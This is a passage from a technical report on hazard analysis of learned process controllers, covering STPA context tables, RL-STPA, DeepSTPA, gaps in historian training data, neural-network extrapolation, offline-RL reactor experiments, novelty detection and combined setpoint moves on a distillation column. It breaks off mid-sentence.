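That procedure comes from Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Until then analysts had found contexts mostly by thinking of them. Thomas writes an unsafe control action as four elements,

$$(SC,\; T,\; CA,\; Co)$$

where *SC* is the source controller, *T* is the type (provided or not provided), *CA* is the control action and *Co* is the context. The context is a set of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with a value, such as "differential pressure: above 96 mbar". Every unsafe control action must also link to at least one hazard. Timing does not need a type of its own, because extra columns record whether the action would be hazardous too early or too late.

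Once the context is expressed as variables and values, the analysts can list every combination in a context table and judge each row. Thomas did this for the valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power station. Four variables with two values each (a ruptured tube, a leak in the feedwater pipe, a leak in the steam line, and adequate cooling from other systems) gave sixteen contexts. Closing the valve was safe in the seven where something had ruptured or leaked and the other systems provided adequate cooling, and hazardous in the other nine.

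For the steam setpoint, a team might choose three variables at three levels each: differential pressure (below 90, 90 to 96, above 96 mbar), overhead impurity (below, at or above target) and feed rate (low, normal or high). That gives 3³ = 27 contexts. Some of them look like this:

| Differential pressure | Overhead impurity | Feed rate | Is raising the steam hazardous? | Is not raising it hazardous? |
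|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 96 mbar | Any | Any | Yes, flooding continues | No |
| 90 to 96 mbar | Above target | Any | Yes, flooding | Yes, off specification |
| Below 90 mbar | Above target | Normal | No, if the increase is small | Yes, off specification |
| Below 90 mbar | Above target | High | Depends on the increase | Yes, off specification |

The row for 90 to 96 mbar contains a conflict, which Thomas defines formally. Let *R(c)* mean that the controller is required to take the action in context *c*, let *H*ₚ*(c)* mean that taking it is hazardous, and let *H*ₙₚ*(c)* mean that not taking it is hazardous. A safe specification then has to satisfy

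$$H_P(c) \Rightarrow \neg R(c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{NP}(c) \Rightarrow R(c)$$

If both kinds of hazard apply in the same context, no rule for the controller can satisfy both conditions. The written intent for the column resolves this conflict by putting the prevention of flooding ahead of product quality. Thomas accepts such rankings in some cases but prefers to change the design so that neither hazard arises. Cutting the feed could achieve this here, but the learned controller has no authority to do it. The table therefore points to the need for an alarm that prompts the operator to reduce feed.

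Context tables can also show which inputs a learned controller lacks. A controller can avoid an unsafe context only if it can recognise it, so Thomas requires the controller's information to include every variable in the hazardous contexts. The team can compare those variables with the policy's input list. If the policy has no input for the status of a reading, it cannot distinguish a good reading from a bad one with the same value, and further training will not fix this.

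The tables grow quickly. Ten variables at three levels give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contexts for a single action, and at a minute per row a team would need about 25 working weeks to judge them. Thomas offers several remedies. Analysts can merge rows where a variable makes no difference. For example, raising the steam is hazardous at every impurity and feed rate both above 96 mbar and between 90 and 96 mbar, so each of these ranges needs only one row, and the 27 contexts for that action shrink to 11. Analysts can also write general rules and have software fill in the rows, which has worked for tables with hundreds of rows. Alternatively, they can start with broad variables such as "emergency" and break them down only where the detail matters.

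Thomas concedes that even a full table depends on the analysts to think of the variables. They also choose the levels, based on where the hazard changes, but a neural network may behave quite differently at 91 and 95 mbar even though both fall in the same band. The table specifies where an action would be unsafe, but testing is needed to show whether the policy would take that action there.

### Actions that are a matter of degree

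STPA fits commands such as "open the doors" better than it fits a steam setpoint, where the question is usually how much. Leveson and Thomas include magnitude in the "providing" category. They ask analysts to consider contexts in which an action is never safe, may be too large or too small, or may go in the wrong direction. For a controller that writes a new number every minute, most possible errors fall into this one category, much as they fell under "subtle" in SHARD.

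The size of a safe action also depends on the context. Suppose the column floods at 11.5 tonnes of steam an hour with normal feed and at 10.8 with high feed. A setpoint of 11.2 is then safe in the normal-feed row of the context table and hazardous in the high-feed row. A better entry would be "the controller sets the steam above the flow at which the column floods at the current feed, reflux and pressure". This replaces a list of contexts with a boundary that process engineers can estimate. Leveson and Thomas leave such numbers open in their aircraft brake example, where the system must provide at least a level of braking still "to be determined".

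Formal versions of the categories do not remove the difficulty. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate each type of unsafe control action into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. They point out that "not providing" has two readings. An earlier translation by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used

$$\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow a)$$

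which means that at every time step, if context *c* holds, the controller must send action *a*. Petzold and von Hanxleden prefer a weaker requirement, that the controller send the action at least once before the context ends.

Neither reading works well for the column. If the context is "differential pressure above 90 mbar" and the action is "lower the steam setpoint", the first reading requires a cut every minute. The column takes several minutes to respond, so the steam may end up far too low. Even a single cut of 0.01 tonnes an hour would satisfy the second reading. A team can still use such formulas to search simulation logs for violations if it adds a minimum size for the cut.

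### The missing explanation

In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from an unsafe control action to its causes. Leveson and Thomas list physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, and a flawed process model. The process model is the controller's internal picture of the plant, and it can be wrong because feedback is false, late, missing or misread.

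This works well for causes outside the network. The blocked tapping is false feedback, and a status flag that never reaches the policy is missing feedback. If the reading is a correct 94 mbar and the policy still raises the steam, the analysts can write "flawed control algorithm", but they cannot explain the flaw by inspecting the policy's parameters.

Thomas has since worked to make this step depend less on who carries it out. The slides *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) propose a formal structure for scenarios that starts from a few broad ones and gives reviewers a way to look for gaps. A later set, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), reports that the approach often catches previously unknown flaws but takes longer to teach. The approach may help a team cover the causes around a network, but it does not make the network's parameters easier to interpret.

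### RL-STPA and its drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues respond to this problem by replacing much of the causal analysis with experiments. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), for example, had already applied STPA to a neural network guarded by a separate monitor. RL-STPA instead focuses on a trained policy that nobody can divide into components. The method has three parts.

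First, the analysts split the policy's task into phases. Developers train the policy on the whole task with a single reward, but analysts can test it one phase at a time and score only what matters in that phase. They can identify the phases from the order of events, from expert knowledge, or by grouping states that produce similar activity inside the network. For the delivery drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues chose take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

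The second part is perturbation testing, in which the analysts systematically disturb the simulation and record when the policy fails. The proposed disturbances include sensor noise, readings up to five frames late, a sensor with up to half its view blocked, actuators up to five time steps late, wind and fog. Finally, the developers use the failures to change the reward or the training scenarios, retrain the policy and repeat the analysis.

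The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, with different winds and arrangements of trees. The drone had trained for 20 million time steps. In each test, it started on one side of an obstacle and had to reach a target on the other.

| Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees instead of one, success fell to 90% even without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues plot 20 runs for each of three scenarios: one tree in calm air, three trees in calm air, and one tree in a 9 m/s wind. If the other wind speeds also had 20 runs each, the difference between 100% and 95% is a single failure, too little to show that 4.5 m/s is worse than calm air. The drop to 55% is much harder to attribute to chance.

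They attribute the failures among three trees to avoidance that was too weak, and those in the 9 m/s wind mostly to avoidance that was too weak or too strong. Their table of unsafe control actions lists insufficient magnitude under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas Leveson and Thomas would put it under "providing". Two teams could therefore put the same fault in different categories, which matters when they merge their lists or count the entries.

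The conclusion about safety is less convincing than the tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues judge the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. Yet even in calm air with one tree, where every run counted as a success, the drone came closer than the required 0.25 metres, so the baseline failed their first safety constraint. Each constraint needs its own score because a plant could make the same mistake, counting a simulated run as a success when both products end on specification even though the differential pressure passed 90 mbar along the way.

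The developers then added training stages of three million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not report how the retrained drone performed, so there is no evidence yet that these changes fix the failures or avoid creating new ones.

### Operating regimes in place of mission phases

A distillation column may run continuously for months and has no mission to divide into phases, so a plant would use operating regimes instead. For the example column, these could be normal running near 80 mbar, a change of feed, running close to the 90 mbar limit, recovery from flooding, and the minutes after the controller takes over from an operator or hands control back. Unlike a drone, which passes through all its phases in the same order on every complete flight, the column may go a year without entering some of its regimes, so the team has to start tests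 in them deliberately.

The column's controller is easier to analyse than the drone's policy because it writes three named setpoints, and the team can attach each unsafe control action to one of them. The drone's policy has no separate output for obstacle avoidance, so the analysts had to treat a whole pattern of behaviour as one control action. Suitable disturbances for the column would include a step change in feed composition, noise or delay in the impurity estimate, and a steam valve that responds late.

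The simulator is a bigger problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that theirs is faithful and admit that real flights may reveal further failures. If the plant team tests its policy on the same predictor that trained it, the test shares the predictor's errors. A policy that wrongly raises steam at 94 mbar could look safe in a simulation that also mispredicts flooding. Near the flood point, the team needs a simulator built from the physics of the column, or at least one that did not learn from the same data.

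### DeepSTPA and the developers' control loop

Some of a policy's behaviour results from decisions made before it ran the plant. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. Most of the papers cover vehicles, ships or robots, and none covers a process plant. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation.

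DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA by the group behind HILLS, adds control loops that cover the network's development, from preparing data or a training environment through training and evaluation to deployment. It also adds control loops inside the network, treating its layers as elements of the control structure. It takes "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" from HILLS as subcategories of "providing".

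Qi and colleagues use the example of a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. At the development level, they list an incomplete reward function and a wrong training setting. At the operating level, they list the network's failure to provide the correct braking signal, which ordinary STPA would also find. Inside the network, they list a layer that extracts too little information from its input, and a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true value.

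Treating developers as controllers is a good idea because it lets the team apply all four categories to them. For the column, an entry under "too late" might be "the developers retrain the policy six months after the plant replaced the reboiler". The control structure also shows whether any feedback about floods reaches the people who set the reward. The entries inside the network are weaker because a layer that extracts too little information is a possible cause of a bad output, not an action in a context, and its link to a particular braking failure remains a guess. The causes proposed for the value gap, such as poor generalisation or too few training samples, would fit almost any reinforcement-learning system.

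Qi and colleagues, who invented DeepSTPA, compare it with a published STPA of a braking system. They rate DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards as "comprehensive" and the published analysis's as "partial", but say DeepSTPA takes more time. They did not count the extra hazards or use an independent team. The comparison shows that a larger diagram produces more entries. A plant could leave out the layers and probably still get most of the benefit from the development loop.

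### Language models and the checklist

Because STPA takes a lot of labour, some researchers have tried giving the routine parts to a language model. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, and people decided how finely to separate them.

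The model also went through a checklist for each control action: absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Its published entries are much vaguer than the method requires. One entry is that upgrading the app's language model without thorough analysis can destabilise operations, and another is that delayed actions can cause inefficiency. Neither specifies a system state in which the action becomes unsafe, so an engineer could not turn either into a limit or a test.

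Hong and colleagues warn against relying on the model too heavily and expect developers without safety training to produce shallower analyses. Their position paper gives one example and does not compare the output with an experienced team's work. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write more precise entries.

For a plant, a language model seems most useful for suggesting context variables that the team has forgotten, such as a drain left open or an analyser under calibration. It is poorly suited to filling in tens of thousands of rows, because reviewers would have to check every answer, whereas they can check a handful of Thomas's rules directly. It also cannot resolve a row marked "depends on the increase" from a description of the plant. The team needs a flooding calculation or a plant test to determine whether another tonne of steam an hour floods this column at 88 mbar.

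## Operation in plant states missing from the training data

A context table can list plant states that the column has rarely been in. A learned controller will still write a setpoint every minute in those states, and whether the setpoint makes sense depends partly on whether the training data covered the state. The training data for the example column leave out most of the states that worry a review team.

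### What the historian leaves out

If the column starts up twice a year and each start-up takes twelve hours, start-ups account for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.27% of the record. Shutdowns, floods, low throughput, unusual feeds and weeks with a fouled reboiler are similarly scarce. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) write that companies often have plenty of data on normal operation but little on faults and abnormal states.

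Training makes the shortage worse because it usually minimises an average error in which every hour counts equally. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017), a paper on fitting models to archived data, warns that uninformative data swamp the informative data in a single very large record. Engineers may also delete the unusual hours as outliers or because an analyser was out of service.

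Data compression removes fast changes even from the hours that remain. Many historians use a "swinging door" algorithm, which stores one reading and discards the following ones for as long as a straight line fits them within a set tolerance. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, estimated that the most heavily compressed signal in one industrial data set took up about a ninetieth of its original storage. When they compressed three flow records from BP by a factor of ten, the result missed some cycles of a regular oscillation and understated the variance. Two of the records had been linear but began to look non-linear once the compression factor exceeded three. A neural network could learn this false non-linearity as if it were plant behaviour.

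In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) found that overly aggressive compression hid 35% of short-lived anomalies. One type of neural network predicted a temperature signal less accurately after it was compressed, while linear regression and two tree-based methods predicted it more accurately. That improvement is not very reassuring, because the straight lines in a compressed signal are easier to predict than the behavior of a real plant.

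The trade magazine Control Global criticises engineers who accept a 1% tolerance out of habit. On a differential pressure transmitter with a 200 mbar range, 1% is 2 mbar, which is a third of the gap between the column's 90 mbar limit and its flood point.

Existing control also leaves a gap in the data from ordinary operation. When a heavier feed arrives, the operators or the APC raise the reflux, for example by 3 tonnes an hour. The historian then records almost no change in overhead impurity, because the higher reflux offset the heavier feed. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) uses a simple algebraic example to show that engineers may be unable to recover a process parameter from data taken under feedback control, even if they could do so without the controller. According to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), fitted coefficients can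 even change sign, which causes errors inside the data range too.

Plants can fill this gap by deliberately varying the steam and reflux, but *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) points out that collecting informative data worsens control while the experiment runs. It also describes a sugar mill where a new controller changed the plant's data so much that earlier records were no longer relevant. A learned controller can have the same effect while working as intended. For example, if it moves the column from 80 to 89 mbar to save money, the column leaves the region the operators' records describe.

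### What a network does beyond its data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Their output consists of flat pieces joined at edges. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with twelve of these units to trace a circle, and it produced a polygon with twelve corners. More data helps training put the corners in better places. Beyond the data, nothing bends the outermost piece, so it continues at the same slope.

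Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a precise version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. Take a point $x_0 = t\,v$, at distance *t* from the origin in direction *v*. As *t* grows,

$$f(x_0 + h v) - f(x_0) \;\rightarrow\; \beta_v\, h$$

where *f* is the network's output, *h* is a further step in the same direction and $\beta_v$ is a constant slope. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but experiments with networks of various depths and widths gave the same pattern. Outside the training data, straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99, often starting close to the edge of the data. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

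Other units behave differently but not reliably better. Xu and colleagues found that networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the target was itself a tanh function. Rocha and colleagues tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Although a single GELU unit levels off on one side, the whole network diverged on both sides.

Straight-line extrapolation is especially risky at the flood point. Suppose the column's training data stop at 90 mbar. In that range, more steam and reflux make the products purer, and the predictor will tend to continue that trend past 96 mbar, forecasting purer products from a flooded column. To learn the reversal, the network needs data or physics from beyond the flood point.

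### New combinations of familiar values

A neural network can make large errors outside its training data even when the process is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data and the data extend in every direction. When they held one input constant or restricted the data to some directions, the errors outside the training data became much larger. Plant data often have both faults, because controllers hold some variables nearly constant and move others together.

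In the example column, steam and reflux both follow the feed rate. Suppose steam averages 10 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 0.3, reflux averages 50 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their correlation is 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is while allowing for such correlations:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the list of readings, μ is their average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how they vary together. For two variables expressed as standard deviations from their averages, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation ρ, this becomes

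$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho\, z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Steam at 10.6 tonnes an hour and reflux at 53 give the point (2, 2), at a distance of √(0.4/0.0975) = 2.0. Steam at 10.6 and reflux at 47 give the point (2, −2), at a distance of √(15.6/0.0975) = 12.6. Both points pass a range check on each variable. To reach a distance of 12.6 along the normal diagonal, the column would need 13.7 tonnes of steam and 69 tonnes of reflux an hour, which anyone in the control room would notice.

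The second point could arise when the plant bypasses the heat exchanger that warms the feed. Cold feed condenses some of the rising vapour, so the same separation takes more steam and somewhat less reflux. The trays below the feed carry more vapour than usual, and those above it carry less. The total differential pressure covers both sections, so it can look safe while the lower trays are close to flooding. In this example, they flood at a total of only 88 mbar.

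### Experiments on a polymer reactor

A controller can also take a plant into an unfamiliar state by itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated polymer reactor. The controller learned from records of 100 start-ups under conventional controllers. Its task was to bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ and hold the temperature at 350 K by setting the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every half hour. The coolant had stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in every recorded start-up, but the new controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K.

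At each step, the controller looked for the action with the highest predicted return, meaning the total reward with later rewards counting for less. The model that predicts this return is called a critic. One version used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, and chose the action that maximised

$$\mu - \kappa\,\sigma$$

minus a small penalty for large moves. With κ = 0 the controller ignores uncertainty, and with κ = 3 it avoids actions the data say little about. Another version used decision trees, with or without a separate penalty for unfamiliar actions. Each setting had 15 runs.

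| Critic | Protection against unfamiliar actions | Failed runs | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | None (κ = 0) | 13 of 15 | 568 K |
| Gaussian process | Uncertainty penalty (κ = 3) | 0 of 15 | 356 K |
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 375 K |
| Decision trees | Novelty penalty | 0 of 15 | 364 K |

In the 13 failures, the controller raised the coolant to 400 K after a median of ten hours and the reaction ran away. Yet the critic had predicted returns with an R² of 0.978 on recorded start-ups kept out of its training. A second type of Gaussian process scored 0.979 on the same start-ups, but at κ = 1 it typically spent all the time after start-up outside familiar conditions, while the first type stayed within them. Chan and colleagues also fitted the two types differently, but a plant still cannot accept a controller just because it is accurate on past data.

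None of these critics was a neural network. Chan and colleagues used one simulator with one starting state, varied only the measurement noise between runs, and chose κ = 3 on the same noise sequences they report. They did not test the controller after a disturbance or an equipment change had pushed the reactor into a new state. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained neural network policies on recorded runs of a similar reactor. Their baseline policies settled away from the target and performed worse near it, until a second network corrected their actions.

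*Generalist AI Control* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested a learned controller on a stirred-tank reactor with measurement noise and disturbances that were absent from training, and the controller kept the reactor closer to its target than a conventional linear controller did. It also tested the reactor with a limit on how fast the input could change. Bypassing the feed preheater is a harder test because it changes how the column responds to steam, whereas noise and slow actuators don't change the process itself.

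### Whether simulation fills the gaps

Runs in a simulator built from plant data add no measurements of states missing from that data. Vendors can argue that training in simulation still covers far more situations than the plant has ever been in. The PTQ article makes this claim for the Big West refinery, where the controller learned from "hypothetical scenarios" as well as recorded ones. The same article describes the simulator as a deep neural network built from historical data. If that data contains no cold feed, any simulated run with cold feed is an extrapolation.

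Optimisation makes the errors more harmful. Suppose ten steam setpoints are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The setpoint that looks best will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, or 2.5 if there are a hundred setpoints. The errors are larger where data is scarce, so the search tends to end up there. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, describe the same effect in reinforcement learning from historical data. The algorithm looks for the highest predicted value among actions the data may not contain, overestimates it, and produces a policy that exploits nonexistent value. The coolant at 400 K is an example of this effect in a reactor.

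A physics-based simulator would be better, but Durkin, Stolte and colleagues note that accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes will not have one. They are also slow to run. For a single column, a heat balance and a flooding calculation may be enough to check the few regimes that matter.

A learned simulator is useful close to its data. It can replay recorded disturbances in a new order or combine good moves from different shifts. In the reactor study, the κ = 3 controller achieved a median return of 13,464, compared with 12,327 for the best recorded start-up. A plant that banned everything absent from its records would lose that improvement, so the team needs to know which gaps in the data are dangerous.

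### An inventory of missing regimes

The team can find many of the gaps by comparing a grid of the ways the plant could run with the hours recorded in the historian. *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (2025) used a similar grid to test fault detection, simulating the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark chemical plant, with 16 health states across 6 operating modes. The procedure below adapts the idea to the example column and is not a published method.

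1. List the operating modes from the procedures and shift logs: start-up, shutdown, normal rate, low throughput and recovery from flooding.
2. List the equipment states from maintenance records and from the bypass lines on the plant drawings, such as everything in service, preheater bypassed and reboiler fouled.
3. List the feeds, including any that the planners expect to buy: usual, heavy and light.
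4. Combine the lists, which gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 regimes here, and strike out the impossible ones with a reason.
5. For each remaining regime, count the hours in the historian, the separate occasions, and the hours left after the developers filtered the data.
6. Where there are plenty of hours, check that steam, reflux and pressure moved, and did not always move together.
7. For each regime with too little data, decide whether to run a plant test, do a calculation or keep the controller switched off.

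Part of the result might look like this for two years of data with the usual feed. The figures are illustrative.

| Mode | Equipment | Hours recorded | Occasions | Hours used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | All in service | 13,900 | Many | 13,600 |
| Low throughput | All in service | 620 | 9 | 590 |
| Low throughput | Preheater bypassed | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| Normal rate | Preheater bypassed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
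| Recovery from flooding | All in service | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Start-up | All in service | 48 | 4 | 0 |

The operators cut the feed rate the only time they bypassed the preheater, so the historian has data from the normal rate and from a bypassed preheater, but not from the two together. A team that listed operating modes and equipment states separately would find data for each and overlook the missing combination.

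The number of separate occasions on which the plant ran in a regime matters as well as the total hours. At one reading every fifteen seconds, the 31 hours with the preheater bypassed provide 7,440 rows, but they all come from one event. The team needs data from at least two occasions to train on one and test on the other. It should hold back a whole occasion for testing, because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. Chan and colleagues note that the random split used for their decision trees put rows from the same start-up in both the training and the test data.

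The fifth step takes much of the work because many data historians don't record the operating mode or the position of a bypass valve, so someone has to reconstruct these from maintenance records. The inventory can also miss regimes, since it contains only those that someone thought to list.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector can detect operating regimes that nobody listed. It compares the current readings with the training data and raises an alarm, or switches the controller off, when they differ too much. This is useful because, as Markussen and colleagues warn, an AI system in a situation outside its training will not necessarily trigger an alarm, which leaves people to notice the problem themselves.

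The Mahalanobis distance is one possible measure, but it works best when the data form a single cloud. If the column runs at either full or half rate, the average lies between the two, where the column never operates, and the detector would rate that point as the most normal. Chan and colleagues instead measured the average distance to the ten nearest training records, which works when the data form separate clouds. They counted a step as unfamiliar if this distance exceeded the 99th percentile of distances in recorded runs kept out of training.

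An alarm threshold set at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary operation. With a check every minute, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore it. Raising the threshold to the 99.99th percentile cuts false alarms to about one a week but misses more unfamiliar states.

A single unusual input can also be hard to detect among many others. For 200 independent, normally distributed inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. A five-standard-deviation shift in one input adds only about 25. The change would be much easier to detect by monitoring a few well-chosen groups of inputs, such as steam, reflux and feed temperature.

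Fault detection also depends on the monitoring method. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated small faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. Monitoring based on principal component analysis, which summarises the readings by a few linear combinations, missed all of them, while methods that allow for curved relationships detected at least some. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode of that plant may not work in another, so a planned change of mode could trigger an alarm.

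A detector can measure novelty correctly without measuring danger. With decision trees and the novelty penalty, the typical reactor run spent 35% of its first twenty hours outside familiar conditions, and none of the 15 runs failed. Rocha and colleagues found something similar with an artificial test function. For 56.3% of the queries far from the training data, that data was enough for a model with the right underlying formula to predict the answer, yet distance measures rated these queries as the most uncertain. Groups of neural networks, whose disagreement is meant to reveal uncertainty, gave wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

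The novelty penalty in the reactor study also shows how a detector can fail inside a controller. The penalty came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs and usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. At one typical moment, the penalty varied by at most 0.024 points across the possible actions, while the trees' predicted return varied by 247. The penalty mostly affected choices between actions with nearly equal predicted returns, though that was enough to prevent the four failures. When Chan and colleagues added the same penalty to the second type of Gaussian process with κ = 0, every run ended in thermal runaway. Without the penalty, every run also failed, but typically by settling at the wrong concentration.

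### A worksheet entry for the column

The inventory lists operation at normal rate with the preheater bypassed as a gap in the training data, and the heat balance shows why this state is dangerous. The entry below lists the gap as a cause and uses the same illustrative numbers as before.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | The controller raises the steam setpoint at normal feed rate with the feed preheater bypassed and the lower trays about to flood, at a total differential pressure of 87 mbar |
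| Causes | The training data contain no hours in this regime; the predictor extrapolates the benefit of extra steam; the policy has no input for feed temperature |
| Consequences | The lower trays flood at a total of 88 mbar and both products go off specification |
| Safeguards | The alarm at 90 mbar sounds only after flooding has begun; a detector on steam and reflux together would flag the state earlier, but the plant has not installed one |
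| Actions | Measure the differential pressure across the lower trays separately; add feed temperature to the policy's inputs and retrain it with data from a plant test; until then, switch the controller off before anyone opens the preheater bypass |

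## Coordinated moves of several manipulated variables

The preheater entry covers only the steam setpoint, but the column's controller writes three setpoints every minute. Their combined effect can flood the column even when each setpoint would be harmless alone.

The controller moves its outputs together because each one affects several controlled variables. In a distillation column, more reflux makes the overhead product purer, but it also carries light liquid down the column and makes the bottoms product less pure. More steam has the opposite effects, so making both products purer takes more reflux and more steam. LibreTexts' *MIMO using model predictive control* explains that model predictive control sends its moves to the lower-level control loops as one set. A policy network also calculates its outputs together. Coordinated moves are therefore part of the design intent, and the review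 team has to examine their combined effect.

### Three setpoints at their limits

Suppose the column's differential pressure starts at 80 mbar, and the DCS lets the controller raise the steam from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour, raise the reflux from 50 to 60, and lower the column pressure from 5.0 to 4.6 bar. At these limits, the steam adds 7 mbar of differential pressure, the reflux adds 6 and the lower column pressure adds 6. All the numbers are illustrative.

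| Setpoints at their limits | Differential pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 87 mbar | Below the 90 mbar limit |
| Reflux | 86 mbar | Below the 90 mbar limit |
| Column pressure | 86 mbar | Below the 90 mbar limit |
| Steam and reflux | 93 mbar | Above the limit, no flooding |
| Steam and column pressure | 93 mbar | Above the limit, no flooding |
| Reflux and column pressure | 92 mbar | Above the limit, no flooding |
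| All three | 99 mbar | Flooding, which starts at 96 mbar |

Making all three moves at once is a sensible response when a difficult feed pushes both products off specification, because lower pressure also makes most mixtures easier to separate.

The table assumes that the effects are additive, so each move adds the same amount whatever the other two setpoints are. On a real column they may interact. If steam and reflux together added 3 mbar more than the sum of their separate effects, those two moves alone would reach 96 mbar and flood the column. If the three effects offset one another by more than 3 mbar in total, all three moves together would not flood it. The first case is more likely near the flood point, where liquid already drains slowly.

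A HAZOP team can easily miss the last row of the table because it examines one node at a time. On the steam line, "more steam" leads to 87 mbar, which looks acceptable. The team reaches the same conclusion for the reflux line and the condenser, possibly on different days. Pasman and Rogers warn in *HAZOP* that nobody can guarantee such a team has reviewed every possibility. Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues (2024) write in *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* that HAZOP traditionally considers "one failure at a time" to keep time and cost manageable.

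Someone may still suggest all three moves at once, but the others may dismiss the idea as "double jeopardy". The consultancy Process Improvement Institute defines this as two independent causes existing at the same time, and estimates that truly simultaneous causes occur about once in 10,000 years. One of its examples is adding too much catalyst to a reactor while the agitator has failed.

That reasoning does not apply to a controller, because the three moves are not independent. Three unrelated faults, each present 1% of the time, would coincide for about half a minute a year, but a single policy can make all three moves whenever the impurity readings are high. The study leader should explain before the team starts that the scenario has one cause.

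Mokhtarname and colleagues propose simulating the combinations. They varied the causes of deviations on a polymerisation plant, one at a time and together, and trained neural networks on the results to predict how severe a combination would be. Such a simulation could also include the controller's setpoints, provided it represents flooding correctly.

### Strong and weak directions

Joint moves can also become much larger than the plant needs. Engineers describe the steady effect of each manipulated variable on each controlled variable by a gain, the change in one per unit change in the other. A gain matrix has a row for each controlled variable and a column for each manipulated variable. O'Connor, Lim and Elnawawi (2022), in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, use this example:

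$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta y_1 \\ \Delta y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta u_1 \\ \Delta u_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two manipulated variables, $u_1$ and $u_2$, have nearly proportional effects. Raising $y_1$ by 1 and $y_2$ by 3 takes one unit of $u_1$. Raising $y_1$ by 1 while holding $y_2$ constant requires raising $u_1$ by 61 units and lowering $u_2$ by 30, two large moves whose effects almost cancel. The plant therefore has a strong direction, in which small moves have large effects, and a weak direction, in which large moves have small effects. Engineers call a plant ill-conditioned when moves of the same size have very different effects in the two directions.

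An error of 1.6% in one gain can double the moves. If the true value of the last gain is 6.2, the correct moves are only +31 and −15. A controller that has learned 6.1 still makes moves of +61 and −30, and $y_2$ falls by 3 instead of staying constant. If the true value is 6.0, no combination of moves can change $y_1$ without also changing $y_2$.

The pair of moves is also dangerous if the plant carries out only part of it. If a limit in the DCS stops $u_2$ at −20 while $u_1$ still moves by 61, $y_1$ rises by 21 instead of 1, and $y_2$ by 61 instead of 0.

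Engineers measure this sensitivity with the relative gain, which for a two-by-two matrix is
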